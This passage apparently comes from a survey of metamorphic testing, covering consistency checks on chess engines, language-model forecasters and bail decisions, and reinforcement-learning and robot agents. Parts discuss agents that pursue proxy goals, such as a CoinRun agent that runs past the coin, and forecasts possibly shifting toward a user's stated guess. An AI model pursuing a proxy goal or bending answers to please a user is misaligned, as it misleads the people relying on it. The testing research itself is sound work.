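In all these cases a person could have judged most of the answers, given enough time. That is no longer possible when a system is better at the task than any person. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, but people cannot reliably correct a strong engine's evaluation of a single position. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such systems with rules of the form

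P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

This is the general form of a metamorphic relation, extended to any number of inputs, where f is the system, P is the input relation and Q is the output relation. People must be able to verify P and Q, but they don't need to be able to verify any single answer.

Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. For each position it returns a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (that player will win), with 0 for a draw. They tested four relations:

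- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation, because direction on the board matters only for pawns and castling.
- If White and Black exchange set-ups, the resulting position is equivalent to the original with the colours swapped, so its evaluation should match.
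- If a player makes the move that the engine itself recommends, the evaluation should hardly change, because it already assumes the best play from both sides.

For the forced and recommended moves, the tester has to compare the two evaluations from the same player's point of view, since the turn passes to the opponent. The recommended-move relation also needs some tolerance, because even a good evaluation can shift slightly with each move as the game's result becomes less uncertain.

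For three of the relations, the researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of games. The board transformations required pawnless positions, which are rare in master-level games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. The table gives the share of positions where the evaluation changed by more than each listed amount.

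| Relation | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation of about 180 of the pawnless positions by more than that, although neither makes any difference to the game. The higher rate for board transformations may be partly due to the artificial positions, so the table does not establish that this relation is the best at finding faults.

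Some of these errors could lose a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Leela evaluates a position by exploring possible continuations, and it failed less often when it could search further. Raising the limit eightfold, from the 400 search steps (nodes) used in the main tests to 3,200, reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

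The researchers also searched for failures deliberately, replacing random sampling with a genetic algorithm that keeps altering positions to make the engine's evaluations disagree as much as possible. With 1,600 nodes, its first run raised the share of pawnless positions with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%. It did no better than random sampling for differences above 0.1 (3.7% against 3.8%), and it found fewer differences above 0.05. The advantage was confined to severe failures, which random sampling is most likely to miss.

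Stockfish, another engine stronger than any human, also violated all four relations, although most of its evaluations differed by no more than 0.25. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) repeated an earlier study of Stockfish under the same conditions and found the same inconsistencies. But the earlier study had used randomly generated positions, endgames and checkmate problems, and the engine had searched only ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which uses similar relations to test language models on chess positions, reports that Stockfish was much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games. A violation rate therefore depends on the source cases and test settings as well as the system.

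### Forecasts and bail decisions

A forecast about 2035 can't be checked against the outcome until then, but it can be checked now for consistency with other forecasts. Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to the language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and tested four relations between the answers. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to one. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Predictions for a quantity that can only rise, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should not fall from one year to a later one. Finally, the probabilities of two events, and of each given the other, should satisfy Bayes' rule.

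The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of the tests on negated questions, 12.5% on rewordings, 16% on quantities over time, and 58.8% on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. The researchers also asked exactly the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

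They then instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations on negated questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

The same paper includes a test of bail decisions. The researchers made ten altered versions of each of 1,560 criminal suspects' records, changing the number of past crimes or the seriousness of the charge, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. A worse record should never turn a refusal into an approval, but it did in 78 cases (5%).

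Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the forecasting work to ten relations and put their violations on a common scale. They imagined a trader who bets against the forecaster at prices set by its own probabilities. If the probabilities contradict each other, the trader can guarantee a profit whatever happens, and the size of that profit measures the inconsistency. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

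V(p, q) = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This score is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the team set as the threshold for a violation. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but that pair scores about 0.057 because the formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. On questions from prediction markets, the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, exceeded the threshold in 24% to 65% of cases, depending on the relation.

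Across the forecasters the team tested, those that were more inconsistent were generally less accurate. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Violations of the relation for conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation relation, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that violated it less tended to be slightly less accurate.

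When the researchers corrected a forecaster's answers to satisfy one relation, it became more consistent on that relation, but its accuracy and its consistency on other relations did not reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything, the counterpart of the sine program that always prints 0, passes three of the ten relations.

More recent models are still inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including several released in 2026, with 365,100 queries about the next movements of a stock's price. They measured inconsistency as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked from a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins whatever happens. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Someone who bought bets on the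 separate ranges and sold one on the combined range would gain the difference, 0.0334, or 0.0111 per unit staked.

The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across the fifteen models, while their Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models (those with less exploitable probabilities) also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, the model the researchers studied most closely, gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, so chance was not the main cause of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could make the incoherence about ten times worse, but asking about all fourteen events in one query almost eliminated it.

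That last result may help explain why most models did very well on two simple consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Both compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event. A model asked about related outcomes together can reconcile its answers, so separate queries are a stricter test. They are also closer to ordinary use, where questions arrive one at a time.

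Andrews and Sarkar also note that coherence differs from accuracy. A forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give experimental evidence of the difference in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which tests several ways of making the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system with web search consistent. Adjusting the numbers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. The best method trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% but left some violations, reducing the various measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

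Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which training a forecaster on event outcomes reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training did not target consistency.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest study of metamorphic testing on language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that spelled out metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 different relations. They built 36 of these into a tool called LLMORPH and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between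 two people or things.

On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes, and it ranged from zero to 80% across the relations. All three models are now well behind the best available, so these figures are more useful for comparing relations than for judging current systems.

A violation can occur even when one of the two answers is right. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes an example with GPT-4o. The passage said only that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which features are formed by glaciers. The prompt told the model to use only information from the passage and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". After the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The disagreement was enough to report a fault, but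 someone had to read the passage to tell which answer was wrong.

The datasets in the main study came with correct answers for the source cases, so the researchers could check how often this happened. The approximate shares of all tests were:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In roughly half of the violations, the model had answered the source case correctly. Some of these violations come from real errors on the follow-up case that an ordinary test with labelled data would have missed. The 27% is a bigger problem for anyone relying on passed tests, because when the model got the source case wrong, it still satisfied the relation nearly three times out of four, often by making a similar mistake on the follow-up case.

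The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so this figure is an average over combinations, not an estimate of the share of real faults among all the violations the tool reported. The false-positive rate varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed too much or too little. One relation adds spelling mistakes that should not affect the answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms arose when the tool compared answers. It used a second language model to score how similar two texts were, and that model could score two differently worded answers as different when both meant "unknown". Some questions also had more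 than one right answer. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model could give one answer and then the other without making a mistake.

Whether a change to the input makes a valid test can depend on the kind of output. As an example of a reasonable relation, Zheng and colleagues say that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change a verdict of "positive". But Cho and colleagues warn that replacing "great" with "superb" may rightly raise a numerical score of how positive the review is.

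Repeating the tests removes only some of these problems. The team ran all 99,099 failing cases nine more times; 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. Repetition can help filter out chance failures, but it doesn't correct a bad transformation. Among the hand-checked cases, 46% of the false alarms caused by transformations recurred in every run, compared with 21% of the real faults, so a tester who kept only the most repeatable violations would keep many of these false alarms.

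Research combining metamorphic testing with language models has grown quickly. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies published up to April 2026. Of these, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models or systems built on them, 34 use language models to help write relations and tests, and some do both. Their topics include invented facts, social bias, computer code, dialogue and agents.

### From inconsistent answers to goals

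To infer a goal, a tester needs to find a pattern across violations as well as count them. In the bail experiment, for 5% of suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo approved bail only after the suspect's record became worse. An unreliable decision rule explains these reversals well enough, so they are weak evidence that the model had the goal of releasing people with longer records. If worse records had led to bail in most cases, a single description, such as "prefers worse records", would have accounted for many decisions and deserved to be taken seriously.

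A system with the wrong goal can also pass. For example, a chess engine that evaluated positions by counting the pieces on each side would have the proxy goal of winning pieces, which often helps to win games but sometimes loses them. Rotating the board or exchanging the set-ups leaves the player to move with the same piece advantage or deficit, so this engine would always pass both relations, while Leela, which plays far better, occasionally fails them. The forced-move relation does meet the separation condition for this proxy, because the count changes whenever the forced move is a capture.

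The direction of a change in an answer can be more informative than inconsistency alone. Among the remarks that Andrews and Sarkar added to their prompts, one of those that increased incoherence most was that the user's gut feeling put the probability at around 70%. Their measure records how far a set of probabilities is from coherence, so it cannot show whether the answers moved towards 70%. A tester who suspected that a model was trying to agree with the user could vary the number in the remark and check whether the forecasts changed with it, much like moving the dish in the maze while leaving the cheese where it was.

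Some of the difficulties with language may be smaller for agents in games. It is easier to establish whether an agent touched a coin than whether two sentences mean the same thing, so comparing outcomes should cause fewer false alarms. The transformation can still go wrong, for example if a tester moves the cheese to a place the mouse cannot reach. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists new relations for agents among the open problems. In its example, changing the order in which a system calls its agents should not alter the final answer, provided the order does not matter to the task. This relation, like those for chess and forecasting, checks an answer and does not move a goal.

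## Relations for agents trained by reinforcement learning

A chess engine returns one number for each position, but an agent in a game produces a whole run, in which each action affects what it observes next. A relation for such an agent therefore has to specify how two runs should compare. Researchers have worked out two ways of doing this in detail. Relaxation requires the agent to do no worse in an easier situation than in a harder one. MDPMORPH mostly requires runs from identical or nearly identical starting states to be similar. Both methods were designed to find unskilled or unstable behaviour, and neither group of researchers tried its method on an agent like the one in CoinRun that runs past the coin.

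### Failures that no policy could avoid

A crash in a driving simulation is easy to detect, but it may not be the policy's fault, because the traffic may have left no way out. Earlier work on testing such systems mostly searched for situations in which they fail, which assumes that a well-designed system could always have avoided the failure. To tell an avoidable crash from an unavoidable one, a tester would have to know what the best possible policy could do from the same state, which is often as hard to work out as the original task is to solve.

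*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to identify avoidable failures without finding the best policy. Suppose an agent gets through heavy traffic safely, and the tester then removes one car and runs the agent again. If the agent now crashes, the crash was avoidable, because a situation that can be handled safely can still be handled safely when it is made easier.

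A policy fails when it reaches a state the agent should avoid, such as a crash. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails when it starts from state s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve from s. The policy π has a fault at s if P(π, s) is greater than P*(s).

The definition of an easier state uses the simulator's random seed, a number that fixes all the chance events in a run. State t relaxes state s if, for every policy πₛ, there is a policy πₜ that succeeds from t with every seed for which πₛ succeeds from s. In Highway, the team's driving game, t might be s with one fewer car. πₜ can then make the same driving decisions from t that πₛ makes from s. The other cars never change lanes or speed, so decisions that avoid them from s also avoid them from t.

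Now suppose that t relaxes s, but π fails more often from t than from s. The proof that π has a fault at t takes three steps:

1. Take the best policy for s. By the definition, some policy for t succeeds with at least the same seeds, so P*(t) ≤ P*(s).
2. No policy does better than the best one, so P*(s) ≤ P(π, s).
3. By assumption, P(π, s) < P(π, t).

Putting these together gives

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t),

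so π fails from t more often than it needs to. For example, suppose an agent crashes in 10% of runs in heavy traffic and in 30% of runs after the tester removes a car. The best policy for heavy traffic crashes at most 10% of the time, and so does the best policy for the lighter traffic. The agent's 30% is therefore too high, and the tester has shown this without calculating either optimum.

A version of the argument also works for single runs. If π succeeds from s and fails from t with the same seed, some other policy would have succeeded from t with that seed. Such a failure is weaker evidence of a fault, because a decision that leads to a crash with one seed may be the safest choice on average.

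### From the proof to a testing tool

The team built these ideas into a tool called π-fuzz, which first collects a pool of varied test states. To add a state, it starts from an initial state or one already in the pool, lets the agent take a few random actions, and keeps the resulting state if it differs enough from those already in the pool. After building the pool, π-fuzz applies one of three oracles to each state in it.

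- The main oracle runs the policy 50 times from the test state to estimate how often it fails. It then makes a harder version of the state, for instance by adding a car at a safe distance, and estimates the failure rate again. If the policy fails less often from the harder version, the oracle reports a fault at the test state. It tries up to 500 harder versions.
- The fixed-seed oracle runs the policy once from the test state. If the policy fails, the oracle tries up to 500 harder versions with the same seed, and reports a fault if the policy succeeds from any of them.
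- The extended oracle covers test states from which the policy succeeds with the chosen seed. It makes 500 easier versions and reports each one from which the policy fails.

The proof concerns true failure probabilities, but 50 runs give only estimates. If two states are equally dangerous, the harder one will often look safer by chance, and hundreds of comparisons create many opportunities for this error. The paper leaves proper statistical bounds to future work.

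The size of each change also matters. A policy that copes with heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an almost empty road, so comparing these two conditions would rarely reveal a violation, even if the policy had many faults at levels of traffic in between. π-fuzz therefore makes one small change at a time, such as adding or removing a single car.

### Results in Highway and LunarLander

In Highway, the agent drives along a two-lane road with fast traffic on the left and slow traffic on the right. It can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. It loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for reaching the end, with a discount that rewards arriving early. The game is simple enough that the researchers could compute perfect oracles, which find every fault in the pool, and use them to measure how many faults relaxation missed. The table gives averages over eight 24-hour runs.

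| Type of fault | Found by relaxation | Found by a perfect oracle | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails more often than necessary | 553.2 | 588.7 | 94% |
| Avoidable failure with a fixed seed | 71.2 | 79.8 | 89% |

The fixed-seed counts are much lower because the basic fixed-seed oracle skips every test state from which the policy happens to succeed with the one seed used. The team also tested a simpler rule, which requires a policy that succeeds from a harder state to choose the same action in the easier one. This rule found only 40.3 of the fixed-seed faults. It compares only a single action, so it misses cases where the agent starts the same way in both states and makes its mistake later.

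The lead author, Enişer (2025), repeated the experiments for a doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, with similar results. The thesis reports 631.6 faults against 650.1 for the perfect oracle, and 73.5 against 82.0 with fixed seeds. The extended oracle found about 16,000 more fixed-seed faults in Highway, because it can report many easier versions of a single test state.

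Results from LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft on its legs, show why testers need to check whether a failure was avoidable. The game is too complex for a perfect oracle, so the researchers took the test states from which the policy had crashed and searched for a way to land safely. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable. According to Enişer, the search had 15 minutes per state to examine the possible trajectories, and the proportion was so high because the random actions used to create test states often made a safe landing impossible.

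To relax a LunarLander state, the team lowered the ground, which gives the lander more time. This is less obviously valid than removing a car, because a lander that fires its engines in the same sequence has farther to fall afterwards. The new state is easier only if some policy can use the extra height to slow down. Of the faults found in LunarLander with a fixed seed, 98% also passed a stricter test that compared failure rates over many seeds.

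Enişer also tried to improve the policies by starting some training runs from the states where π-fuzz had found faults. In Highway, the retrained policies had fewer faults and earned as much reward as the originals. In LunarLander, the benefit appeared only among policies that earned about 3% less reward, and there was no benefit in BipedalWalker, a game about a two-legged robot on rough ground.

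### Moving the coin to an easier place

Relaxation with the changes that π-fuzz makes would not catch the CoinRun agent. Removing an enemy or filling in a pit makes a level easier, and an agent that runs to the right will usually reach the end at least as often as before. Running past the coin also doesn't count as a failure under the definition, since the agent never enters a state like a crash.

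A tester can fix the second problem by checking for success, so that a run fails if the agent dies or if time runs out before it collects the coin. The definition and the proof still apply as long as the state records the time and whether the agent has collected the coin.

The tester then has to relax the level by moving the coin. In the corridor, moving the coin from cell 9 to cell 0 makes it easier to reach, because it is then two steps from the start instead of seven. The "right end" policy succeeds in the source case and fails in the follow-up case, and the proof shows that the failure was avoidable.

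The tester needs to put the coin somewhere off the path that the agent took in the source case. If the coin were on that path, an agent that ignores it would touch it by accident, as with cell 6 in the corridor, so the relation would fail the separation condition. The source case shows that the agent can reach the places on its path, but for a coin elsewhere the tester needs other evidence that it is easy to reach, such as a shortest-path calculation.

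In a game without chance events, the coin does not have to be closer. Eniser and colleagues point out that every solvable state then relaxes every other solvable state under their definition. A given policy always produces the same run from a given state, so either some policy succeeds from that state or none does. The tester can therefore place the coin anywhere within reach, because an agent that misses it has failed at something possible. The source run still shows that the agent can play the game, but the tester no longer needs it to prove that the failure was avoidable.

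The advice to make small changes does not apply to testing goals either. Small changes help find faults of skill, which tend to appear near the limit of what a policy can do. A proxy goal shows up in levels where it and the intended goal require different behaviour, and these levels may differ greatly from the original. To expose a wrong goal, the tester should move the coin a long way without making it harder to reach.

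### Comparing costs as well as failures

A later method includes success in its definition of a fault. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) deals with classical planning problems, in which every action has a known effect and cost and the agent has to reach a goal state. The cost of the policy's plan from state s is c(s), which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal, and the cost of the cheapest plan from s is h*(s). The policy has a fault at state t if c(t) > h*(t).

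Their program analyses the planning problem in advance and computes a function D, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on how much cheaper t is than s:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t).

If the policy reaches the goal from s, and

c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t),

then it has a fault at t. The reason is that c(s) cannot be lower than h*(s), so the condition implies c(t) > c(s) − D(s, t) ≥ h*(s) − D(s, t) ≥ h*(t).

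In the corridor, let each step cost 1. Reaching the coin costs 7 in the source case and 2 when the coin is in cell 0, so D can be as high as 5. The "right end" policy never reaches the coin in cell 0, so its cost is infinite and it fails the test. An agent that walks to the right-hand end first and then comes back for the coin takes 16 steps. That is within the limit of 20, so the agent would pass a simple check of success, but it would fail the cost comparison because 7 − 16 is −9, well below 5. A cost relation can thus detect an agent that pursues something else on its way to the intended goal, as the agent in Keys and Chests did when it collected spare keys.

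D can also be negative, which means that t may be harder than s, but only by a known amount. The tester can then move the coin farther away and still specify how much extra difficulty is acceptable.

The team tested its program on neural-network policies for nine standard planning problems. The simplest version of the program compared each test state with up to ten altered copies, each differing from it in one variable. Its success varied a great deal between problems. In Satellite, a problem about scheduling observations, it found faults at 42.7% of the test states, while all the methods in the study together found them at 58.4%. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the figures were 11.0% and 84.1%. Sharing cost limits between test states and adding a conventional search for better plans worked much better.

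If the position of a coin were one of the variables, a program like this could move the coin without a person specifying that its position mattered. The program would need a complete model of the planning problem and a way to compute a useful value of D for that change. π-fuzz needs only a simulator, but a person has to specify what makes a state easier.

### The nine relations of MDPMORPH

MDPMORPH, a framework that Li and colleagues published in 2025, requires less knowledge of the particular game. Its nine relations are meant to apply to any agent and environment that satisfy three assumptions.

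- The environment is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how much a small change can matter. For some constant L, the distance between two next states is at most L times the distance between the states and actions that led to them. The rewards obey a similar limit.
- The agent is memoryless and deterministic. It chooses its action from the current state alone, and it always chooses the same action in the same state.
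- All the randomness comes from noise in the way the environment changes state.

In symbols, with P(s, a) standing for the next state after action a in state s, the first assumption requires

‖P(s, a) − P(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L(‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖).

Li and colleagues had to adjust their experiments slightly to fit their assumptions. They made each agent always take the action with the highest probability, and they added noise to two of the three environments because those had none. When they checked whether the rewards were Lipschitz continuous, they considered only smoothly varying quantities and left out abrupt signals. CoinRun's reward is entirely abrupt, jumping from 0 to 10 when the agent touches the coin, so two almost identical states can have very different rewards if positions in the game vary continuously. Li and colleagues say that their tool can still find faults when the assumptions do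 not hold, but may also raise false alarms.

Three of the relations concern the agent's first action, four concern several steps, and two concern the whole episode. In the table, "noise" means a small random change to the starting state, "shift" means adding a constant to it, and "scaling" means multiplying it by a constant. The last three columns give the average share of deliberately damaged agents that each relation detected.

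| Change to the start | What the relation requires | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Similar first action | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Shift | Similar first action | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Scaling | Similar first action | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| None | Enough extra reward in a longer run than in a shorter one | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Noise | Similar final states | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
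| Shift | Similar final states | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Scaling | Similar final states | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| None | Similar states throughout | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| None | Similar rewards throughout | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

For a car that has to stay in its lane, the fourth relation would require 60 seconds of driving to earn more reward than the first 10 seconds, by at least a set margin. The relations on final states allow the car to correct itself after a slightly different start, as long as it ends up driving in much the same way.

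Even when an agent is deterministic, noise in the environment can make two runs from the same starting state differ. Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, give an example from CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. One damaged agent balanced the pole in the source case. In the follow-up case, from the same starting state, it kept pushing the cart the wrong way and the pole soon fell. This violates the relation that requires the two runs to have similar states throughout.

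### Thresholds and mutants

Words like "similar" and "enough" must be defined by numerical thresholds, and the right thresholds differ between environments. A user who knows the environment well can choose them by hand. Otherwise, MDPMORPH learns them from the agent. Each threshold starts at zero. The program runs 4,000 test cases on the original agent, loosening the threshold when the agent violates the relation and tightening it slightly when it does not. It also runs damaged copies of the agent to check that the thresholds are still strict enough to detect faults. The aim is to find thresholds at which the original agent never violates a relation and as many of the damaged copies as possible do.

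The team made these copies, called mutants, by altering the agent's neural network in one of eight ways, such as adding random noise to the weights, swapping two neurons, or disabling a whole layer. For each environment, it made 20 mutants of each kind, for a total of 160. It used 80 of them to set thresholds and the other 80 for evaluation.

The evaluation used ten sets of 100 source cases for each environment. A relation detected a mutant if at least one pair of runs in a set violated it. Averaged over the nine relations, the detection rate was 0.73 in CartPole, 0.93 in LunarLander and 0.87 in BipedalWalker. All 240 evaluation mutants violated at least one relation, and 149 violated all nine. The original agents violated none, even on the cases held back for evaluation.

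Most of the mutants were badly damaged, however. The table shows how often they completed the ordinary task.

| | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Average mutant | 6.8% | 41.6% | 20.5% |
| Mutants at least as good as the original | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

In these environments, a tester could have distinguished 231 of the 240 mutants from the originals just by comparing how often they completed the task. The relations also detected the other nine, which is more impressive because those mutants completed the task at least as often as the originals, though they presumably behaved less consistently.

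### Why MDPMORPH would pass the CoinRun agent

The source cases come from the range of starting states used in training, and none of the nine relations moves the goal, so in CoinRun the coin would be at the right-hand end in both runs. When the coin is there, the corridor's three policies produce the same states, actions and rewards. Any relation that compares these quantities must therefore give the same result for all three policies, whatever its threshold.

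If the tester supplied starting states with the coin somewhere else, an agent that consistently ran past the coin would still satisfy most of the relations. Two runs from the same start would visit the same places and earn the same reward of zero, so they would satisfy both whole-episode relations. The agent might fail the relation that requires extra reward in a longer run, because it would earn nothing however long it played. But if the program had set that relation's threshold using runs of the same agent on those levels, it would have loosened the threshold until the agent passed.

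The program counts every violation by the original agent as a false alarm, so both papers restrict the learned thresholds to regression testing, which checks whether later versions of a system have become worse. Such testing could miss even a later change of goal if the tests kept the coin at the end, because the new agent would run there as steadily as the old one.

The detection rates are little evidence of how well the method detects wrong goals, because most of the mutants fail in capability. A mutant that played well but pursued a proxy would be a more relevant test, but the study had no mutants built for that purpose. MDPMORPH lets users add their own relations, so a tester could write one that moves the coin and checks whether the agent touches it. That relation would need no learned threshold, because the result is either yes or no.

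### Rules extracted from a policy

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use metamorphic relations to look for decisions that an agent has learned in one situation but not in equivalent ones. Their program extracts simple rules from an agent's choices, such as "do not go north if there is a wall to the north" in Pac-Man. It then rotates each rule to cover the other directions, forces the agent to obey the whole set, and measures the reward. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had failed to generalise the original rule. In eleven Pac-Man and driving environments, between 5% and 16% of these trials revealed a weakness. Randomly generated rules did better in three of the driving environments and worse in the other eight environments. Combining the helpful rules raised the average score in the largest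 Pac-Man level from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, but training the agents for twice as long gave no improvement.

This method would probably find nothing wrong with the agent's goal on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, because no change of direction could earn the agent more reward. The extracted rules might reveal more. If the observations included the direction of the coin and none of the rules used it, the tester would have a reason to suspect that the agent was pursuing a proxy goal and to design a relation that moves the coin.

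### Comparing an agent with other agents

A second agent that avoids a failure also shows that the failure was avoidable. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a "challenger" on runs recorded during an agent's safety testing. Both agents then start from the same state, and the method reports a fault if the challenger earns more reward. Across five simple control and walking tasks, it found an average of 2,518 faults per task. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) takes the comparison policies from earlier stages of the agent's own training. Its method can also switch between policies during a run, so an earlier policy can help even if it never reaches the goal by itself.

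These comparisons have the same difficulty with goals, although they do not use metamorphic relations. He and colleagues treat a challenger's failure to do better as confirmation that the original agent is close to optimal. That does not follow if both agents have learned the same proxy, which is likely when all the recorded runs come from levels with the coin at the end. If the recordings included levels with the coin elsewhere, the original agent would sometimes have touched it by accident and received the reward. A challenger trained on those runs might learn to go for the coin, and would then do better than an original agent that does not.

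### A tool for writing the tests

Gross and colleagues built Gimitest to make such tests easier to write for different environments. Most simulators for reinforcement learning have a "reset" function that starts an episode and a "step" function that carries out an action. Gimitest lets the tester insert code before or after either function to change the environment or record what happens. The team applied relaxation to CartPole by starting the pole closer to upright, and found more than 100 cases where the agent balanced the pole from the harder start but dropped it from the easier one. A smaller angle is not always easier, because a pole that leans left while swinging right has more room to recover than an upright pole with the same swing. But since CartPole has no chance events, each case is still a fault as long as some policy could have balanced the pole from the start where the agent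 dropped it. For CoinRun, the tester could add code after the reset function to move the coin, then use the log to see whether the agent touched it and, if not, where it went.

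## Relations for robots and language-model agents given tasks in words

The CoinRun agent always had the same task, so a tester could move its goal only by editing the level. Many newer agents take their task from a sentence, such as "pick up the apple" or "book the cheapest flight", so a tester can change the goal by changing only the words. But such an agent may act without using the instruction, and many of the relations that testers write for these agents cannot detect this.

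### Five relations for robot arms

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands for a robot. Developers usually test these models with a success check for each task. In a picking-up task, for example, the robot may have to lift the right object by at least 2 cm and hold it there for five consecutive frames. Someone has to write a check for each kind of task, and these checks ignore how the robot moved. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the trajectories of the robot's gripper.

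They measure the difference between two trajectories by the Fréchet distance, d_F. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

Their five relations follow two patterns. In "trajectory consistency", the tester makes a change that should leave the trajectory largely the same. In "trajectory variation", the change should alter the trajectory in a predictable way. The table lists the relations. In it, δ is a threshold, Δp is the distance and direction that the target moves, and α and β are constants. All the inequalities are approximate.

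| Pattern | Change | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Replace the verb with a synonym ("grab the apple") | d_F ≤ δ |
| Consistency | Add an object that is not in the way | d_F ≤ δ |
| Consistency | Change the brightness of the light | d_F ≤ δ |
| Variation | Negate the task ("don't pick the apple") | d_F ≥ δ |
| Variation | Move the target object | α‖Δp‖ ≤ d_F ≤ β‖Δp‖ |

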